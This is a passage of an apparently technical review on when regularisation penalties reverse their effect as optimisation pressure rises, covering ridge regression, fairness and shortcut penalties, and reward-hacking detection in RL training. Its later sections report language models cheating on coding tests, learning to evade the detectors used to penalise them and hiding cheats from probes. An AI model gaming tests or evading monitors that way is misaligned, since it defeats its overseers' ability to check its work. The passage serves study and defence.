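A penalty of 3 reduces the small model's error from 0.300 to 0.231 but raises the large model's error from 0.244 to 0.290. This is a true reversal because only the model's capacity changes, not the penalty or its weight. The penalty of 3 starts to raise the error when the hidden penalty reaches about 1.7. Once the hidden penalty exceeds 3, any positive explicit penalty raises the error, so a developer who tries smaller and smaller weights will find that zero works best.

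A negative penalty rewards large weights and is safe only within limits. In this example it must stay above −5, because at −5 it cancels the hidden penalty and the formula for the weights no longer works.

### Conditions for a negative optimum

Kobak and colleagues simulated data with 64 examples and weakly correlated features. Every feature had the same effect on the label, and the signal had ten times the variance of the noise. The best penalty was 31 with 50 features, fell below zero at around 600, and was −150 with 1,000. With 1,000 features, the error rose as a positive penalty grew, so the penalty of 31 that worked best with 50 features would increase the error.

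A large number of features does not cause this on its own. When the features were uncorrelated, the best penalty was a tenth of the number of features, or 100 for 1,000 features. Correlated features share one direction in which the data vary a great deal, and in the simulation the label depended only on that direction. The other directions had little variance and no signal, so they acted like the useless features described above. When there are fewer features than examples, by contrast, a theorem from 1970 guarantees that some positive penalty works better than no penalty.

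Results on real data were similar. Kobak and colleagues predicted ten chemical measurements in the livers of 64 rats from the activity of their genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly helped. With all 3,116, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and close to best for another four. They did not try negative penalties on these data, but they did when predicting the value of handwritten digits using 64 training images and 2,000 random features. In 20 of the 100 training sets, the error grew without limit at some negative penalties. Averaged over the other 80, the best penalty was about −80.

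Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give more general conditions for large datasets. Let φ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and s_j the variance of the data in direction j. If λ is the explicit penalty per example, the total penalty μ solves

$$\mu=\lambda+\varphi\cdot\operatorname{average}_j\!\left(\frac{\mu\,s_j}{s_j+\mu}\right).$$

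The second term on the right is the hidden penalty. If every variance is 1 and λ is 0, μ is φ − 1 when φ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. So the hidden penalty is 9 when there are ten times as many features as examples, and 0 when there are fewer features than examples. In the latter case, Patil and colleagues prove that the best explicit penalty is never negative, provided the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

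With more features than examples, the answer depends on where the signal lies. Let b_j be the true weight in direction j, and k_j = μ/(s_j + μ) the fraction of it that the total penalty removes. If there is no noise, the best explicit penalty is negative whenever

$$\frac{\sum_j b_j^2 s_j k_j^2}{\sum_j b_j^2 s_j k_j^3}>\frac{\sum_j s_j k_j^2}{\sum_j s_j k_j^3}$$

at every total penalty above the hidden one. Each side is 1 divided by a weighted average of k_j, and only the left side gives extra weight to directions with signal. The condition therefore holds when shrinkage removes less in those directions than elsewhere, which means that the signal lies where the data vary most. For example, if μ is 1, the signal lies in a direction with variance 9 and nearly all other directions have variance 1, the left side is 10 and the right side about 2. If all the variances are equal, so are the two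 sides, and the condition fails. Noise adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the left side, which pulls it towards 1. The right side is always above 1, so with enough noise the condition fails too.

### Shifts between training and test data

A shift between training and test data can make the best penalty negative even when it would not otherwise be. Suppose the training data vary equally in all directions, but the test data vary mostly in the direction that carries the signal. Mistakes in that direction then matter more, and shrinkage reduces the weight needed there. Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty can be negative in this case, though only with more features than examples.

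The best penalty can be negative even with few features if the relationship between features and label changes between training and testing. In the one-feature example without noise or a hidden penalty, if the true weight is 1 in training but 2 in testing, the estimate 10/(10 + λ) matches the test weight at λ = −5. Patil and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, removing some digits from the test data to create a shift. The best penalty was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. These results do not show a reversal as defined here, because the shift changed the penalty's sign while the model's capacity stayed the same.

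A negative adjustment may also correct a penalty that was too large. In *A Ridge Too Far*, Kim and Oh (2025) study small datasets in which much of the signal lies in directions of low variance, the opposite of Kobak and colleagues' case. Ridge penalties shrink these directions most. A penalty of 1 keeps 90% of the weight in a direction with variance 9 but only 50% in a direction with variance 1. Kim and Oh prove that when the starting penalty is conservative, the best adjustment can be negative if the reduction in bias outweighs the extra noise. This kind of over-regularisation can occur without a large model or strong optimisation.

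The usual ways of choosing a penalty can miss a negative optimum. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) calculate the best penalty from a formula for the expected error when the inputs stay the same and only the noise in the labels changes. This formula always gives a positive penalty, because a model that fits every training label has no systematic error on those inputs, so the formula leaves out the harm from the hidden penalty. Their method still did nearly as well as possible on new inputs in a wide range of simulations. Patil and colleagues note that most software searches only positive values.

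The reversal is well established for linear models with many features, but there is little evidence of it in the neural networks that developers now train. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) also derives negative optimal penalties for ridge regression, and one of its experiments suggests that zero or negative penalties can help certain two-layer networks. Kobak and colleagues say that their results do not explain deep networks.

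### Worst-group training

A penalty computed on training examples can have little effect if a large network memorises those examples. Suppose developers penalise the gap between a network's average losses for two groups of people. If the network has memorised the training set, the losses might be 0.001 and 0.002, so even a penalty weight of 10 adds only 0.01 to the objective. On new examples the losses might be 0.1 and 0.8, but the penalty does not include that gap.

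Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found the same problem in a method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This method changes the main objective instead of adding a penalty, but it too has nothing left to correct once every training loss is near zero. They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label:

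- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 photographs of birds, with waterbirds mostly shown against water. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs have such a word where one sentence follows from the other.

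The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for the group on which each network did worst.

| Dataset | Length of training | Average objective | Worst-group objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | short | 6.7 | 86.0 | +79.3 |
| Waterbirds | long | 60.0 | 76.9 | +16.9 |
| CelebA | short | 25.0 | 88.3 | +63.3 |
| CelebA | long | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0 |
| MultiNLI | short | 66.0 | 77.7 | +11.7 |
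| MultiNLI | long | 65.7 | 66.4 | +0.7 |

After long training, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, whichever objective they used. By then, the worst-group objective had no effect on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It still helped on Waterbirds, though much less than after short training. It never did worse than the average objective, so its effect did not reverse.

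Strong weight decay also preserved the benefit on the two image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which stopped the networks from fitting every training example. With the worst-group objective, accuracy for the worst group rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With the average objective, it fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because when a network cannot fit every example, errors on a rare group add little to the average loss. The penalty helped with one objective and hurt with the other, but this too is not a reversal, because the objective changed, not the optimisation pressure. These image networks contain normalisation layers, so part of the effect may have come from a change in the effective learning rate. On MultiNLI, which used a different kind of network, stronger weight decay made no difference or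 made results worse.

Even with strong weight decay, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. This makes training concentrate on small groups even when their training loss is already low. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

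*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) questioned how much such tests reveal, because most of this research assumes that the data contain only one shortcut, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Real data often contain several, and Sagawa and colleagues' method protects only against shortcuts whose groups developers have labelled.

### Fairness penalties that overfit

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested fairness penalties that had worked on linear models and small networks. They trained a large network to detect five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of about 223,000 chest X-rays, and penalised differences between men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. The table shows the gap in AUC between the sexes, averaged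 over the five conditions.

| What the penalty equalises | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Rates of false positives and false negatives | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Share of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The training gap was close to zero even without a penalty, so the penalties had almost nothing to reduce. Two of the three penalties gave a larger test gap than no penalty. The equal-loss penalty narrowed the test gap, but for one of the conditions it widened the differences between age groups.

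However, the test set had only 234 images, so a few patients could change these gaps considerably. The penalties changed the gap by at most 0.004 on the validation set, which had about 45,000 images. The results are therefore good evidence that the penalties had little effect, and only weak evidence of harm.

Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to the validation set, which the network had not memorised. The test gaps were 0.054 to 0.091, again larger than without a penalty. The gap on the validation set rose slightly, to between 0.008 and 0.010. Overfitting cannot explain that rise, since training had penalised unfairness on those images. The penalties did not measure the gap in AUC directly, and must also have been poor substitutes for it.

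Their experiment on face recognition gives stronger evidence of harm. They trained a network on photographs of 9,177 people and required it to separate women's faces more widely from one another than men's. On new photographs of people it had seen in training, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of 1,000 people it had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. Testing only on people seen in training would have missed this harm. A simple penalty on the difference in loss between men and women made the network fairer on its training data but hardly changed the gap on new data.

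Neither experiment shows that a penalty's effect reverses as models grow. Earlier studies found that some of these penalties helped small models, which would be consistent with a benefit that disappears or turns into harm as capacity increases. But Cherepanova and colleagues did not test this by training networks of increasing size on the same data, with and without each penalty. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) accepts their account of overfitting and proposes training the network normally, then applying the fairness penalty while adjusting only the last layer. This leaves far fewer parameters with which to memorise the penalised examples.

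### Penalties against shortcuts

Some penalties are meant to stop a model from using a shortcut at all. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that these penalties can also suppress the causal features, which the model should use.

A linear example shows how. Suppose a label is the sum of a causal feature and noise, each with a variance of 1. The shortcut is a copy of the label with a little more noise, of variance 0.5, so in training it predicts the label better than the cause does. In the test data, the shortcut varies just as much but has nothing to do with the label. With unlimited training data, the results are:

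| Penalty | Weight on cause | Weight on shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 8 on both squared weights | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.91 |
| 8 on the shortcut's squared weight only | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.04 |

The ordinary ridge penalty in the second row shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so the model still relies twice as much on the shortcut as on the cause. The best penalty weight here is 8, but even then the test error is barely below 2, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Above 8, over-regularisation raises the error again. Penalising the shortcut alone works much better because it moves weight to the cause.

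A ridge penalty can create reliance on a shortcut. If the causal feature determines the label exactly, an unpenalised model gives the shortcut no weight. Suppose both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A ridge penalty of 1 then reduces the causal feature's weight from 1 to 0.37 and raises the shortcut's from 0 to 0.28. Splitting the weight between two similar features lowers the penalty, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1.

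Hong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic and real-world data. They describe the suppression of causal features as over-regularisation, which is not in itself a reversal of the penalty's effect.

In a neural network, a penalty on the shortcut's weights can also lose its effect because a later layer can compensate. If a first-layer unit takes only the shortcut as input, halving its incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged but cuts a squared penalty on the incoming weight to a quarter.

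Hong and colleagues also identify conditions under which a penalty can remove a shortcut without harming the causal features. In the linear example, the penalty must distinguish the shortcut from the cause, and the cause must predict the label well enough by itself. If developers penalised the cause's weight by mistake, the test error would be 3.52, worse than with no penalty.

Labels for the shortcut make such mistakes less likely. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, use them to penalise only the statistical links between predictions and shortcut that should be absent according to a causal model of the data. They found that this made predictors more robust in a setting where a model could in principle predict just as well without the shortcut. Penalising every correlation between the predictions and the shortcut would also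 penalise a model that used only the cause, because the cause and the shortcut are correlated in the training data.

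## How to tell that a penalty has reversed

Few published experiments could detect a reversal, because most lack either runs without the penalty or a second level of optimisation pressure. A test needs both, along with a measure of the true value that was not used in training.

### The basic experiment

Developers choose a measure of optimisation pressure, such as the number of training steps, and several levels to test, including at least one higher than they plan to use. They then train the system with and without the penalty, keeping the penalty's weight and everything else the same. The difference between the two systems' held-out scores at each level estimates the penalty's effect. If the penalty goes from improving the score to worsening it as pressure increases, this indicates a reversal.

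When the scale is training steps, developers can get every point from one long run by saving the model along the way. However, many runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so a model saved halfway through a long run differs from the final model of a run half as long. When the scale is model size, every point needs its own runs, and other things may change along with the policy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeats Cundy and Gleave's training with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the larger models also yield better lie detectors, so any change in the penalty's effect with size reflects both a stronger policy and a stronger detector.

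The held-out measure has to count the benefit a penalty removes as well as the harm it prevents. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) studies clinical models whose users can correct the intermediate concepts behind a prediction. Training against the worst-case corrections reduced the harm that corrections did, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced their benefit by more, so the error after correction rose. In a separate test on bird photographs, penalising harmful corrections directly gave almost the same harm, benefit and error as simply scaling down the model's response to corrections. A crude substitute like this is a useful extra comparison because it shows whether a penalty does more than make the system respond less.

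Wong and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same programming problems with the loophole closed. Its performance shows how much skill the system could have learned. Comparing a penalised model with it can therefore reveal whether the penalty prevents cheating mainly by preventing learning.

The measure also has to be able to get worse than it was without the penalty. On Wong and colleagues' standard problems, every unmonitored run cheated, so the share of runs that cheat could not rise. The share of attempts that succeed honestly is more informative. In *hacktrace*, it was 5% to 8% without a penalty, and 27% to 32% with penalties of weight 2 or 10 based on the paper's own detector.

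### Why varying the weight is not enough

Developers often test a penalty by training at several weights for the same length of time. This can find a good weight for that length, but it doesn't show whether the effect changes sign as pressure rises. The earlier three-option example, in which a penalty catches an open shortcut but misses a rarer and more harmful one, shows the problem. The table gives the penalty's effect on the true value.

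| Penalty weight | 100 samples searched | 1,000 samples searched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.63 |
| 1.5 | +0.81 | −0.26 |
| 50 | +0.81 | −0.26 |

A developer can see the reversal only by holding the weight at 1.5 or 50 and comparing the 100-sample and 1,000-sample columns. A developer who tried all four weights only at 100 samples would conclude that any large weight works, while one who tried them only at 1,000 would conclude that the penalty never works.

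Training length made a similar difference in *hacktrace*. Over the first 120 steps, with a penalty weight of 1, cheats made up 29.8% of passing solutions when the penalty used the paper's own detector and 38.8% when it used a detector based on self-reports. With the longer training described earlier, the share fell to zero with the paper's detector and rose to about half with the self-report detector. A 120-step test would have missed most of the difference between the two penalties.

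A negative effect at one point in training may also be temporary. *Honesty Is a Race* uses a model's success rate before training to predict the ratio of rewards at which honesty breaks down. Just on the safe side of that threshold, honesty fell to 0% in one model and 7% in another, then was still recovering in both when training ended. Measuring at several later points would show whether such a fall lasts.

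### How many runs to compare

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently, so comparing one run with the penalty to one without gives little evidence of its effect. Even a large difference across ten runs of each kind could be due to chance. If 2 of 10 runs go badly without the penalty and 7 of 10 with it, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. This means that if the penalty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time.

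With twice as many runs and the same proportions, 4 of 20 against 14 of 20, the p-value is about 0.004. Even if the true failure rates were 20% and 70%, an experiment with ten runs of each kind would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only about 43% of the time. Very small experiments cannot reach it. Zhou and Tao (2026) point out in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that even three failures in three runs against none in three gives a p-value of 0.1.

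A claim of reversal needs two reliable differences, a benefit at low pressure and harm at high pressure. Testing more points makes it easier to find where the sign changes, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Developers can avoid this added risk by deciding in advance which two points they will use to test for reversal and using the others only to describe the curve.

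Measuring a numerical score usually takes fewer runs than counting failures, because the score uses more of the information in each run. Using the same seeds and the same order of training data in both groups can also reduce the noise. Testing more outputs from the same run does not replace more runs, because a thousand outputs may measure one model very precisely without showing how the next seed would turn out.

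### Warning signs during training

A full set of paired runs is expensive, so developers usually also watch for signs of trouble in a single run. The best known is a proxy reward that rises while held-out performance falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats this as a signal of overoptimisation but not as a complete definition of reward hacking, because a system may exploit a flaw from the start, or raise its score without getting better or worse at the task. In one case Wahi reports, a prompt change raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

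The gap between the proxy score and the true value can also be misleading. If a proxy overrates every output by the same amount, the gap may be large, but the proxy still ranks outputs correctly and optimising it does no harm. The proxy can level off while the true value keeps falling, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. A fall in the true value does not by itself show that the penalty caused it.

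Another sign is a penalty that is close to zero while an independent measure still detects the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems in which a model could pass the one visible test without solving the problem. Two of their penalties measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, since the usual cheat needed no reasoning. One checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. They used tests that the model never saw to measure how many of its answers were cheats.

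| Penalty | Median reading after training | Cheating answers in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98% |
| Five points checked | 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One point checked | 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |

Runs that differed only in their seed had the same median reading, but some cheated in about a tenth of their answers and others in nearly all. The mean reading did not predict cheating any better. Among the runs with one point checked, the one that cheated most had the lowest mean.

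The size of the applied penalty also did not reveal that the readings had fallen to zero. Zhou and Tao penalised each answer according to how many standard deviations its reading was above the average for answers to the same problem. This rescaling kept the average penalty between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run, however low the readings became.

A reading near zero can also mean that the detector never worked. In the same study, a probe passed its test before training, but during training the software applied it at a different place in the text. Its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended with at least 95% of answers that cheated. Running answers known to cheat through the training software before training starts would catch this kind of error.

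### A detector's accuracy on new outputs

To find out whether a detector has lost accuracy during training, developers need correct labels for outputs from the current model, since accuracy on the original test set may not change. They should track the catch rate and the false-positive rate separately, or use the AUC, because these measures do not depend on how common cheating is. The share of flagged outputs that are cheats does depend on it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest outputs. If half the outputs are cheats, 95% of those it flags are cheats, but if only 1% are, the figure drops to 15%, even though the detector is no worse.

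*hacktrace* used a simple text classifier as a penalty with a weight of 10. By step 240, the classifier's AUC on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it gave the honest solution a higher score than the shortcut in 86% of pairs. Of 344 shortcuts, 339 scored below 0.5. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The paper's own detector, which had played no part in that run, flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

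As with hidden cheating in general, whether this penalty's effect reversed depends on whether developers screen the outputs. Without screening, the penalised model's cheating rate of 46% of passes would still be an improvement on the unpenalised model's 82% to 91% on held-out problems. If developers screened the penalised model's outputs with the same classifier at a threshold of 0.5, about 45 cheats per 100 passing solutions would get through. Screening the unpenalised model would let that many through only if the classifier missed at least half of its cheats, which is unlikely with an AUC near 0.96. With screening, the penalty would therefore probably have done more harm than good by step 240, after helping earlier. This comparison is rough because the two cheating rates come from different problems and different stages of training.

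Such a collapse does not always happen. When the researchers used another simple classifier, based on features of the finished code and tests, its AUC was still 0.98 and cheating was 1.2% over the same length of training.

Developers who use a probe can also look for changes inside the model by running the same text through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a probe first exploited mistakes it already made, and that their internal representations shifted only after cheating had become common, so the shift was a late warning. A shift can also occur when the penalty is working. In runs with new seeds, a probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs suppressed cheating, yet its scores still shifted by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeats of the three original runs showed no shift.

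### Reverse and forward KL

When forward KL stays high while reverse KL stays low, the policy may have dropped either good solutions or wrong answers, and KL alone cannot show which. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty depends on the two policies' probabilities and not on which answers are correct, so it limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. If a reference policy gives each of two answers 50% and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the reverse KL is 0.37 nats and the forward KL is 0.51, whichever answer is correct. Accuracy, however, is 90% if the favoured answer is correct and 10% if it is wrong. Developers who see this gap between forward and reverse KL can check whether the lost outputs mattered by giving the model many attempts at new problems and counting how many it solves at least once.

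### Comparing the training detector with another

Hochberg's incentive model shows when a penalty favours concealment. Hochberg also proposes a divergence test, which compares the detector used in training with an independent one. If both detectors flag fewer outputs as training proceeds, cheating has probably become rarer. If only the training detector flags fewer, the system has probably learned to cheat in ways that this detector misses.

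The comparison depends on calibration, because two detectors can flag different shares of the same outputs without any concealment. If a detector catches a share t of cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest outputs, and a share c of all outputs are cheats, it flags

$$F=f+(t-f)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{F-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose both detectors wrongly flag 5% of honest outputs, and that at the start of training the training detector catches 90% of cheats and the independent one catches 80%. Late in training, the training detector flags 8% of outputs and the independent one flags 35%. The formula gives a cheating rate of 3.5% from the training detector's figures and 40% from the independent one's. Developers would conclude that the training detector now misses most of the cheating.

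That conclusion depends on the independent detector's error rates staying the same. If its catch rate had fallen to 60%, the true cheating rate would be 55%. If training had changed the style of honest answers and raised the detector's false-positive rate to 35%, there might be no cheating.

A detector can lose accuracy even if training never uses it. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to make its text pass as human. In less than a day, the AUC of one detector fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the model became better at evading detectors not used in training. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost accuracy too. When the detector used in training and the held-out detector fail together, the test shows no divergence and gives false reassurance.

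An independent detector of a different kind is less likely to share the training detector's mistakes, but developers still need to recalibrate it on outputs from the current model. They can get the labels for this by checking some outputs by hand or by running code against hidden tests. The checked outputs should include some that neither detector flagged. If 100 of these, chosen at random, contain no cheats, the rate of cheating among all outputs that neither detector flagged is probably below about 3%.

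Even a well-calibrated divergence shows concealment rather than reversal, so the unpenalised runs remain necessary.

### Limits of the held-out measure

The held-out measure is itself a proxy. Hidden software tests can miss a fault, and human judges can prefer a persuasive wrong answer. Wahi recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation actually measures instead of treating it as the true value. If a penalty teaches the system to make errors that both the training reward and the held-out measure miss, its effect could reverse without the held-out measure showing it. Using two measures with different weaknesses, such as hidden tests and a programmer's review for code, makes an undetected reversal less likely.

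A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose models. Suppose they train 20 equally good models and keep the one with the highest score. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, that score will on average be about 3.7 points too high. If developers select the penalised system this way but run the unpenalised one only once, a harmful penalty can look useful. Developers can remove this bias by choosing the penalty and its weight on one set of problems and making the final comparison on another, but it gradually returns if they repeatedly change the system and rerun the final comparison.

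A test also cannot rule out a reversal at pressures higher than those tested. In the three-option example, the reference policy produces the harmful shortcut once in a thousand outputs. A developer who inspected 300 outputs would have a 74% chance of missing it, but a search of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of finding it.

### Predicting the onset

Two recent methods are meant to predict when reward hacking will begin, which could help developers decide how far to test. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied mathematics models whose only reward came from a language model acting as judge. Before training, they measured how often the starting model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get the expected number of rewarded examples per step, which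 they call exposure. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

In the 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the first flaw to be exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this flaw in only six of those runs, and the model's own rate identified it in two. Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation, and no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs. All the exploitation occurred on problems that the original model rarely solved.

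In four further runs, which come closer to testing a penalty, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a fixed rule and predicted which other flaw the model would exploit. They were right in three. The same calculation could help with a penalty if developers counted only answers that both earn the reward and escape the detector.

But exposure predicts only the first flaw to be exploited. In several runs, a second flaw later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second flaw more often, but its exposure before training had been low. The researchers had also fine-tuned the starting models to make the flaws more common, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. A flaw that never appears in 4,000 trial answers could still have a rate of up to about 0.07%, and it might turn up during a long training run.

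Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use runs of a smaller model to predict the onset of cheating in a larger one. Their simulator tracks the probability that a model will answer each training problem correctly, cheat or do something else, and learns from real runs how each batch of answers changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when cheating would reach half of all answers in eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model.

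| Basis for the prediction | Typical error in onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator did better than five real runs because onset varies so much between seeds. A model's cheating rate before training was a poor guide to onset, since some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach the halfway point. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, which let training continue 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

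Neither method predicts when a penalty's effect will change sign. That would require forecasting the true value with and without the penalty, including harm from cheating that the detector misses. The simulator learns from labelled cheats, so a penalty that trains the model to hide its cheating would corrupt the simulator's training data. Small runs also cannot reveal a loophole that only a larger model can exploit.

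## Limiting how far the system is optimised

Developers who cannot correct a flawed proxy reward can still limit how hard they optimise it. They can stop training early, search fewer outputs, or penalise the policy more heavily for making rare outputs common. Each method gives up some of the improvement that more optimisation might have brought.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the policy, once the true value stops improving. This requires a held-out measure of true value, because the proxy reward can plateau too early or too late to show when to stop.

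Stopping when the training reward levels off would have been too late in the ARMOR experiments, where the reward was still rising after accuracy on new problems had peaked. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts under a KL penalty. Stopping at the plateau would have been too early there, because the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs only after the proxy reward had levelled off.

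The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted implies that if training stops at k times the distance at which the gold score peaks, the policy keeps a share k(1 − ln k) of the peak gain. That share is 85% at half the peak distance, 61% at twice the peak distance and zero at 2.7 times, so stopping too early is safer than stopping too late.

Early stopping can also prevent a reversal without anyone knowing its cause, as long as training ends before the penalty's effect changes sign.

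### Limiting selection among outputs

The same idea applies to a finished model that produces several outputs and keeps the best. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) look for the "hacking threshold", the amount of selection beyond which the true value falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Their algorithm for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs that developers have scored with both the proxy reward and a better measure, such as a reward model that needs too much computation for everyday use.

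HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. In best-of-n sampling, the percentile of the output kept has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If v(u) is the average true value at percentile u, the search therefore achieves

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 v(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of this curve is zero.

For example, suppose that 1% of outputs are worthless but get the highest proxy scores, and that every other output's true value equals its proxy-score percentile. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score then gives an average true value of 0.81 with ten samples, 0.36 with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. In general, if a share s of outputs is overrated in this way, the best number of samples is about 1/√s.

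Khalaf and colleagues also tune two variants of the search:

- **Soft best-of-n** picks one of n outputs with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without any training. At the best setting, the proxy percentile no longer correlates with true value among the outputs it picks.
- **Best-of-Poisson** draws a random number of outputs. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

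In one experiment, the proxy matched the true reward except in its top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from an established reward model. Whenever the true reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, it was best not to select among samples.

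Their main theorem, that V(n) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded, non-negative true value, is too general. Suppose the true value is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.9999th, and 0 for all others. V(n) is then 0.61 with 3 samples, 0.05 with 50, 0.99 with 10,000 and almost 0 with ten million. V(n) does have at most one peak if v(u) rises and then falls only once. Developers need not rely on this, because they can estimate the whole curve from the scored sample.

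A harder problem is that the calibration sample may not contain the shortcuts the penalty misses. In the three-option example, the penalty catches an open shortcut but misses a rarer one. The penalised search does best with four samples, and the penalty's effect reverses only at 693, so tuning the number of samples could prevent the reversal. But a calibration sample of a few hundred outputs would probably not contain the rarer shortcut, and V(n) would then appear to keep rising.

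Limits on prompt optimisation are less direct. Wahi points out that capping a prompt's length or the number of edits restricts the text rather than the model's behaviour, and one added line can change the outputs substantially.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the proxy reward is accurate, even if that is far from the starting point. They penalise the gradient of the expected proxy reward J with respect to the model's parameters φ, with a weight γ:

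$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

This favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the reward. At a flat maximum, similar outputs usually get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large difference between the proxy rewards of similar outputs must be an error.

To make this exact, let L be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with the distance between outputs. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is greater than Lδ. When the proxy predicts which output people prefer, its loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

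$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where σ is the logistic function used in DPO. If Lδ is 0.1, K is 2 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

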